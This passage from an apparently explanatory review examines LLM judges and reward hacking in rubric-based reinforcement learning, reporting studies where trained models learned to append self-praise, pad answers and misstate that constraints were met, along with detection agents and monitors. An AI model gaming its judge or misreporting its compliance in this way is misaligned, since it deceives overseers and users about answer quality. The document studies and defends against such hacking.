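A judge that checks both the constraint and the request needs a way to combine the two results. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) face a similar choice in *CreativeBench*, which measures creativity in programming. Some of their tasks ban the technique that an earlier solution used, such as loops, so that the model has to find another method. An LLM judge checks whether the new program avoids the banned technique, and tests check whether it works.

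Against human labels, the constraint judge had 94% precision and 91% recall. If "respects the ban" is the positive class, then in a test with 100 compliant programs, the judge would accept 91 of them and about six programs that break the ban. Those six would be about 6% of the violating programs if the test contained 100 of them, but about 29% if it contained only 20. The paper doesn't report the number of violating programs.

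The creativity score is the average of quality times novelty. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty measures how far the code differs from a baseline solution. The example below compares a product with a sum:

| Program | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very unusual, fails its tests | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| routine, passes | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
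| fairly unusual, passes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The sum ranks the broken program above the routine one that works. The product, like the feasibility gate described earlier, gives no credit for novelty unless the program works.

The same method can combine constraint satisfaction with response quality, as long as a useless answer gets a quality score of 0. If quality were instead scored from 1 to 10, DeepSeek's five numbers would score 1 × 2 = 2, while a full explanation with six numbers would score 0 because it breaks the constraint. The forced answer would rank above a nearly perfect one, although both would rank far below a full explanation with five numbers.

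The two measures also have to be multiplied for each answer before averaging. Suppose half of a model's answers meet the constraint but are useless, while the other half are excellent but violate it. On a scale from 0 to 1, each measure averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But every answer scores 0 on one of the measures, so the average of the products is 0. Wang and colleagues multiply first, which avoids this mistake.

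### Odd answers that are right

A judge that penalises odd answers will catch many forced ones, but some constraints make even a good answer odd. One *CreativeBench* task is to produce a table converting Fahrenheit to Celsius without loops, formatted printing, or the standard formula "or any direct equivalent". Qwen2.5 72B wrote a recursive function, which calls itself once for each row, and replaced the fraction 5/9 in the formula with 1/3 + 2/9.

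Wang and colleagues present this program as a creative success, but their instructions for the constraint judge give recursion that mimics a loop as an example of breaking a ban on loops. The program is also arguably a direct equivalent of the standard formula, since 1/3 + 2/9 equals 5/9. Whether it is inventive or forced depends on the reason for the ban. It succeeds if the aim was to avoid certain Python commands, but if the aim was to find a different method, it is mostly the old method written in another form.

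Another published example shows why an inventive answer still needs testing. The task is to find how many hamburgers someone can make with the ingredients in stock and a budget for buying more. It forbids the usual solution, binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. The model's program instead starts from an estimate that is supposed to be too high and steps down. Wang and colleagues praise this as a new search strategy.

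But the program is wrong. Suppose each hamburger needs one bread roll and one sausage, each costing $1, and the cook has ten rolls, no sausages and $10. Buying ten sausages makes ten hamburgers, but the published code returns five. It assumes each extra hamburger needs a new roll as well as a new sausage, so its estimate is too low rather than too high. The estimate is always affordable, so the program returns it without ever using the new search. The code's unusual structure makes this mistake easy to miss, but a single test with leftover rolls would reveal it.

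CALIF may also undervalue odd but valid answers, because it withholds its bonus from answers that are unlikely given the request without the constraint. The lower bound on likelihood is meant to allow for the constraint, since it comes from the original model's attempt to follow it. But the original models satisfied only 27% of IFBench's constraints. If the attempt ignored the constraint, the bound may be based on ordinary text and too high for any valid answer to reach. This could be another reason why CALIF improves constraint satisfaction less, although Yoon and colleagues didn't test it.

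A quality judge should therefore be given the constraint as well as the request, and should assess whether the answer is useful without penalizing it for being unusual. In the dinner example, a cheesecake steamed in a covered pot needs no oven. A judge that treats baking as the only way to cook a cheesecake would reject it, even though it meets the constraint and gives the guests a proper dessert. To measure this error, researchers could show judges both unusual answers that work and forced answers that meet the same constraint, and count how often the judges reject each kind.

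## Training a model on the judge's verdicts

A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, and the judge scores each one against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 answers per request and set each answer's reward to the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

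Training on a programmatic checker produced forced answers even though the checker was right. A judge also makes mistakes, and training can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose one answer in 100 ends with a claim that it meets every constraint, and this claim sometimes causes the judge to miss a violation. Such answers score slightly higher on average, so training makes them more likely. If each round of training multiplies their odds by 1.5, they make up 37% of answers after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. The problem would barely have shown up in a test of the judge on the original answers, because only 1% of them contained the claim.

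### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a judge adds to a score for features that don't make an answer better, such as self-praise. Noise is random variation that favours no particular kind of answer, so it averages out over many answers. Bias favours the same features every time, so a model can learn to produce them. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while true quality stays level or falls.

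The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage of training | True quality | Bias | Average noise | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Halfway | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.80 |
| End | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |

The judge's score rose throughout training, but the model ended up worse than it began. True quality was still rising in the first half, so that half doesn't count as reward hacking under the definition. Halfway was the best time to stop, but someone who saw only the judge's score couldn't have known this.

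### Answers that praise themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated requests. Another copy of Maverick acted as the judge, and an answer earned a reward only if it passed every criterion. In early experiments, the trained model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed". These resemble the positive distractors in the meal plans described earlier, but here the model learned to add them during training.

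One request was for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, with about half mentioning fruit or vegetables. The trained model followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, and ended by stating that about half the jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables, although four of the five did. The model then revised one joke and repeated the whole set until the text broke off.

He et al. responded in two ways. First, they trained the judge on human verdicts. They used supervised training to teach it to imitate people's verdicts and explanations, then reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with people on each criterion. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised training and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

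Second, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete. They claim that these criteria "fully address" the problem in their experiments. They support this with a general description and one published pair of answers, but don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after the change. In that pair, the new criteria removed the self-praise, but all five jokes now mention fruit or vegetables, so the answer still misses the "about half" requirement.

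Training raised the share of benchmark requests for which the model met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. The judge for this test was o3-mini, which agreed with people about as well as the training judge did. On IFEval, which checks responses with code, the score barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%), although it had less room to rise.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which gave 53.6%, and an equal mix of the two rewards, for which they report 55.7%. The three category scores for the mix average 52.8%, so at least one of these four figures is wrong. The benchmark requires every criterion to pass, which favours training with the same rule.

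The choice of rule also changes how much a judge's mistake affects the reward. If an answer violates one of seven criteria and the judge wrongly marks that criterion as met, an all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1, but a share-based reward rises only from 6/7 to 1. If the answer violates several criteria, one such mistake leaves the all-or-nothing reward at 0.

### A weak judge and a strong one

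Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-oss 120B as judge. They couldn't observe true quality, so they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics, and counted a criterion as met only if all three models accepted it.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check. They then counted those that all three panel members rejected.

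| Training judge | Subject | Share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-oss 120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-oss 120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, levelled off, and fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

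HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but their figures give 19%. The model trained with GPT-oss 120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

By both measures, even the model trained with the weaker judge ended up better than the original, which scored 0.214 on HealthBench. The 65% is the share of wrong acceptances among newly accepted criteria only, so it can rise just because real gains become rarer. For example, with 60 real gains and 40 wrong acceptances, the share is 40%. If real gains later fall to 20, the same 40 wrong acceptances make up 67%.

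Training results differed greatly between the two judges, although their scores in an ordinary test had been fairly similar. Against labels from medical and science experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 and 0.745 respectively, four to six points below GPT-oss 120B's 0.802 and 0.801.

The panel members scored between 0.794 and 0.813 on the same test, hardly better than GPT-oss 120B. Some of the agreement between GPT-oss 120B and the panel may therefore come from shared mistakes. The experts labelled answers by older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the panel is on answers from a model trained on a judge's verdicts.

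Language models also sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances from the four main runs by type. The examples here apply each type to the dinner request.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the total cost and the price of each item, but the answer gives only the total. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer must say that the soup has vegetable stock. It doesn't, but the judge assumes so. |
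| Accepting a related topic or idea in place of the exact one | 29.4% | The answer must explain how three pots can share two gas rings, but it only mentions the rings. |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-oss 120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

The better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained using GPT-oss 120B. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests. Without them, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

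| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material and lose little if some of it was wrong. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as plausible rather than proven because they didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics.

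The prompt for the judges without rubrics may have enlarged the reversal. It instructed them to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts the trained model's long answers at a disadvantage. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, since the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench.

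### Planting a known bias

Wang and colleagues added the bias themselves to make it visible. They trained Qwen3 4B with a judge that scored answers against a rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it was present. They used the score without this bonus as a proxy for true quality, although it still contained any biases of the first judge.

The four features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tested each on health questions and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following requests. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted it as starting at the step where both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

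The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column gives the final score on HealthBench for the health runs and on IFBench for the others.

| Planted feature | Training requests | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
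| None | health | | | 47.4 |
| Friendly closing phrases | health | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | health | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | health | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| None | instructions | | | 33.3 |
| Particular words | instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Fixed layout | instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Within each set of requests, hacking began earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality initially reinforces such features too. With only six runs, it's hard to separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of how common each feature was at the start.

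Self-praise took the longest to spread but did the most damage. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench, and both self-praising models finished well below those scores. A shorter training run might have ended before the problem appeared. The definition of onset doesn't require quality to fall. Two of the health models still finished slightly above the original model, though below the one trained without a planted bias.

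### How well detection worked

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training records. It gets the requests, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-layout run, where the change was gradual.

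Two simpler monitors examined each of 16 evenly spaced points in training on its own. Both missed the hacking in all three health runs, and one had access to the combined score.

The test left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. A detector that always reported hacking would also have caught all six cases. The agent was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying its cause. In the run with friendly closing phrases, it attributed the hacking to padding that commented on the answer itself.

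Mahmoud and colleagues' method needs no outside judge. They show the model being trained the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them from the request alone. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In each of the four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

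The method can therefore help decide when to stop training, but it can't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong. Stopping at the right time also made little difference here. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the model by the training judge's score lowered the panel score by 0.45% to 1.81%, depending on the model's size.

### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A bad answer can earn a high reward because the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by overlooking the beef stock in the soup and marking the meat rule as satisfied. It can also earn one because the rubric is missing a criterion. If the rubric covers only the budget, the meat rule and the oven, the judge may accept six apples as dinner.

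Giving the same rubric to a better judge or a careful person can separate the two causes:

| Cause | Result of the second check | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misreads a criterion | The second judge rejects that criterion | Use a better judge, train the current one, or split criteria that have several parts |
| The rubric never asks the question | The second judge accepts every criterion, but the answer is still bad | Add the missing criterion, including things to avoid |

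*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, which looks for bad answers that pass the current rubric and revises the rubric until they no longer pass. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric asks only about the capital.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The figure was 71.7% when a model only described possible flaws instead of writing an answer that contained them. Models trained with the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

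The evidence that this reduces reward hacking is indirect, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The trained models kept their lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and style, but the study didn't compare the reward with an independent measure of quality during training. The same language model also wrote the rubrics, looked for flaws and confirmed them, so flaws it can't detect would remain.

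Listing every possible error is also difficult. A criterion that Paris must be in Europe wouldn't catch an answer that puts the city on the Thames. A general criterion against false statements would cover both errors, but the judge would have to know the facts.

Some cases are hard to assign to one cause. If a criterion asks for a definition of convergence and the judge accepts a wrong one, the judge may have misapplied the criterion or the criterion may be too vague. The criterion that He and colleagues added against self-evaluation is also a mixed case. Self-praise made their judge misapply other criteria, and the new criterion discourages self-praise without improving how the judge applies the others.

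### Judges used only for evaluation

In these experiments, training repeatedly rewarded whatever the judge wrongly accepted. This doesn't happen when a judge only scores finished answers and no model is optimised against it. The 65% from the medical run therefore can't be used to estimate such a judge's false-acceptance rate, which has to be measured on labelled answers of the kind it will assess. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers is an intermediate case, because it favours answers the judge overrates even though no model learns from the choice.

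A judge used only for evaluation may still have to assess models trained on another judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B made similar kinds of mistakes, so habits a model learns from one judge might also mislead another. Neither study of reward hacking was designed to test this or involved physical feasibility.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following requests with the self-praise bonus, and its IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, its score went from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may give higher scores for some of the habits that hacked models acquire. The model may instead have stayed equally good at general requests. Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between these explanations.
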